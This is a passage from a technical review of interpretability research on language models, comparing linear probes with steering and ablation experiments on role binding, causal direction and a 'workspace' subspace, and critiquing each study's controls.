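In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the workspace part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance of a typical concept's vector. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped the workspace parts of two concepts, the swapped-in item entered the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the remaining parts, scaled to the same size, this happened in 5% of trials. Workspace directions have an advantage because they are defined as the ones that make the model write particular words, but the difference is still large for such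 a small part of the vector.

The workspace might contain "doctor", "lawyer" and "treat" but not who treated whom. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues tested this possibility on Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models, using 2,400 sentences with the swapped roles described earlier. Linear probes predicted whether a given person acted or was acted upon. The first column shows results for probes that read the hidden state at the end of the sentence, with word pairs they had already seen. The second shows results at the person's own token, with new word pairs. Each range covers the three models, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

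| Input to the probe | Sentence end, familiar pairs | Person's token, new pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full hidden state | 97.5–98.9% | 59.4–64.4% |
| Hidden state without its workspace part | 94.9–98.4% | 60.3–62.6% |
| Random subspace of the same size | 58.9–64.3% | 57.5–71.3% |
| Workspace part | 57.3–58.7% | 51.0–52.4% |

Nearly all the readable information about roles therefore lies outside the workspace. The random subspace is a useful control because the workspace part combines only 16 directions, and any part built from so few directions would lose a lot of information. The workspace did worse than the random subspace in every comparison, although only by 1.6 points in the two Gemma models at the end of the sentence. More flexible probes didn't reverse the order.

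The scores of around 98% overstate how well the full state encodes roles in general. At the end of the sentence, the full-state probe was right only 28.3% of the time on new word pairs, far below chance. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to the probing set-up, since all the inputs showed the same reversal. One likely problem is the label, which records whether one particular member of the pair acted. Training a probe on doctors and nurses doesn't determine whether it should track "driver" or "passenger". This would explain a score near 50%, but not one as low as 28.3%.

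The label does not have this problem at the person's own token, where the full-state probe reached about 60% on new pairs. This is some evidence of a general code for roles. In Qwen, however, a probe on the random subspace scored 71.3% on this test and the full-state probe only 59.4%, which suggests that the full-state probe had overfitted to particular words.

**Steering.** Dawlah and colleagues next tried to change the roles. They calculated a direction for each person from the gradients of the model's answer, so moving along it should affect which person the model names as acting. On the smaller Gemma, pushing either way along this direction changed the log-odds of that person by about 1, with the expected sign. A random push of the same size changed them by 0.01.

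This could just be a change in how readily the model writes "doctor". An intervention that adds 1 in every sentence does not change the gap between the two roles (10.25 in the earlier example). Dawlah and colleagues therefore counted only changes in the gap, and expected the gap to shrink if they had altered the role itself.

The gap didn't shrink. In the larger Gemma model, the strongest push widened it by 0.18, while a control push along the direction of someone not in the sentence widened it by 0.22. The other two models also showed no effect beyond the controls.

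This null result is weak evidence for two reasons. The first is that the measure can miss a real effect. If the answer responds in proportion to the push, pushing along even a genuine role direction shifts the answer by the same amount in every sentence and leaves the gap unchanged. The gap shrinks only if the response levels off once the role is already clear. Swapping the roles, as Feng and Steinhardt swapped tags, would be a clearer test.

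The second reason is that a check on the strength of the edits failed. Dawlah and colleagues swapped the workspace directions for two people, such as "doctor" and "nurse", which should have changed the name in the answer. The probability of the other name rose by at most 0.005, a tenth of the minimum they had set in advance. They edited one token position in one layer, while Gurnee and colleagues made their successful swaps at every position, so the edits may have been too small. Dawlah and colleagues acknowledge that either an irrelevant direction or a weak edit could explain the steering result.

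**Ablation.** The third experiment removed the part of the hidden state along its ten most active workspace directions. To separate damage to roles from general damage, Dawlah and colleagues compared two tasks. One asked who did the action, and the other asked which of the two people matched a description of their profession:

deficit = share of the role margin lost − share of the profession margin lost

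A margin is the average log-odds in favour of the correct answer. In the larger Gemma, ablating the workspace directions at the person's token lowered accuracy on roles from 99.0% to 74.0%. The deficit was 0.275, compared with 0.006 when ablating a random subspace of the same size, and it was similar with two other versions of the workspace directions. Ablating them at the end of the sentence had no such effect. In Qwen, the deficit was at most 0.014.

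Dawlah and colleagues count this as damage in only one of the three models, the larger Gemma, but the smaller Gemma had almost the same deficit at the person's token (0.273, against 0.101 for the random subspace). They did not count that result because the profession task failed a check that the two tasks were equally difficult. The effect may therefore not be limited to the larger Gemma.

In the larger Gemma, removing the workspace hurts the model's answers about roles even though a probe can barely read roles there. The workspace could contain something the model needs in order to work out or report the role, without containing the role itself. For instance, removing it may weaken the link between the role and the word "doctor". So a probe's failure is no more reliable than its success as a guide to what the model needs.

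### Causal direction and yes/no answers

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, studied causal direction, or which of two events causes the other. Their 80 questions had texts that contradict common sense, such as one about a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe trained only on texts that agree with common sense identified the causal direction at least 96.9% of the time in nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. The models' yes/no answers were right 35–52.5% of the time, roughly what guessing would achieve.

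Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the causal direction but fail to express it. However, each question is paired with one that asks about the reverse direction, and they acknowledge that the probe's label partly follows the form of the question. A probe might therefore score well by detecting which event the question names first.

A better-controlled test used six kinds of text. In some, one thing directly causes the other, and in others the two only occur together or share a common cause. On Qwen2.5-14B, the probe and the model's yes/no answers were both right every time. This supports the claim that the relation is decodable, but shows no gap between the probe and the answers.

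Changing the answer format gives better evidence of a gap between decoding and use. Qwen2.5-7B was right 26.3% of the time when it answered yes or no, but 98.8% of the time when it chose between two causal directions labeled A and B. The model can apparently use the information to answer in one format but not the other. However, the correct option seems always to have been A, so the test should also have included the options in reverse order.

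Ding and Zhang then took the main direction in which the hidden states for a question and its twin differ, and removed it from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B. This cut the difference between the model's next-word probabilities for the two questions by 96%, while removing a random direction left the difference almost unchanged.

They take this as a sign that the model uses the direction. But the main difference between two final-layer states is bound to account for much of the difference in output, because only the output step follows that layer. They also tried LEACE, which removes everything a linear probe could use to predict the label, and it cut the difference by only 22%. If the direction mattered because it carried the causal relation, LEACE should have had a similar effect. The direction probably also carries a lot of other information that distinguishes the two questions.

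**Changing the answer.** Setting the hidden state to a more typical value along this direction left accuracy at about 50%. The edit was small because the typical values for texts that agree with common sense and texts that don't differed by only about half a standard deviation. Going two standard deviations past the typical value also had no clear effect, but with 80 questions the test could have missed a change in accuracy of up to ten percentage points.

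Replacing the whole hidden state appeared to work better. Ding and Zhang took 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly and, for each, inserted the final-layer state from a similar question that agreed with common sense and that the model had answered correctly. The model then answered 57.1% of the 42 correctly, compared with 31.0% when the state came from a random question. But the model computes its next word from this state alone, so the edited model must give the other question's answer. The 57.1% is the share of cases in which that answer was also right for the original question. It doesn't show that the model contained the correct answer and failed to express it. A fairer test would make the same replacement in an earlier layer, using texts that differ only in their causal direction.

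### The best directions for reading and for steering

A correlated direction can make a probe accurate without being much use for steering. Suppose two numbers in a hidden state rise and fall together from text to text, and only the first is also affected by the concept in question. On average it is 1 higher when the concept is present. If both numbers have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, a good probe can use the second to cancel most of the background variation in the first:

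score = first number − 0.9 × second number

With normally distributed values, this increases the probe's AUROC from 0.76, using the first number alone, to 0.95. But if the model's output depends only on the first number, a push along the probe's direction is only 74% as effective as a push of the same length that changes just the first number, because part of it changes the second number instead.

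Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested how often this happens, using a family of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the mean hidden states with and without the concept, and Σ describes how the states vary within each group. When λ is small, w corrects strongly for background variation, as in the example. When λ is very large, w is Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally, so that no direction would do better just because it was applied more strongly.

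The experiments covered truthfulness and review sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96–0.98, while Δμ reached only 0.60–0.89. The best directions for steering, however, were closer to Δμ than to the probe directions in all six combinations of model and concept. A wider test over ten layers gave the same result in 59 of 60 cases. Agarwal's work on pooling also found a gap between detection and steering.

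How well a probe's direction steers the model depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe's direction steered only 21–64% as strongly as Δμ. For sentiment, it steered about as well as Δμ, partly because the probe and the steering experiment used different texts. When the texts matched, directions with a strong correction steered sentiment much less well.

These are single concepts rather than relations between two items. The same geometry applies to relation probes, but the size of the effect for them is unknown. If an edit along a relation probe's direction fails, researchers should also try the difference between means or a direction calculated from the model's answers. Feng and colleagues calculated a direction from the model's answers for their propositional probes, and Dawlah and colleagues did the same for roles, so a weak edit is a more likely explanation for the null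 result from steering roles than a merely correlated direction. In the cell-based binding study, directions fitted to labels did shift the model's answers as predicted, so a probe's direction can sometimes be used both to read a relation and to change the model's answers.

### Information that comes back

Even a strong edit along the right direction can fail if later layers restore what it removed. Elazar and colleagues tested this by erasing part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT and training new probes on the layers above. For words visible in the input, the later probes lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy after removal from any of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points after removal from the higher layers. For masked words, the pattern was roughly the opposite, and removal from the second layer caused a lasting drop in probe accuracy.

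The method removes only what a linear probe can read, so a later layer could recover the property from information encoded non-linearly. Attention could also copy it from other tokens that still encode it. If editing one layer leaves the answer unchanged, that is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't need the property, especially if the layer is an early one.

Gurnee and colleagues found that changing the part of a concept's vector outside the workspace altered the model's answer in 5% of trials. They suspected that later layers were copying the change back into the workspace. They tested this directly by repeating the edit while holding the relevant workspace values at their normal level in every layer and at every position. The edit then never changed the answer, so the original effect had passed through the workspace.

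The same method could help with the slot study. Researchers could edit the previous character's trait at Bob's position, hold the states in Alice's sentence fixed, and block the final position from attending to them. If the answer then followed the edited copy, the copy would be a backup that the model does not normally use. If the answer became a guess, the model would be unable to use the copy for this question, even though a probe can easily read it from the same vector.
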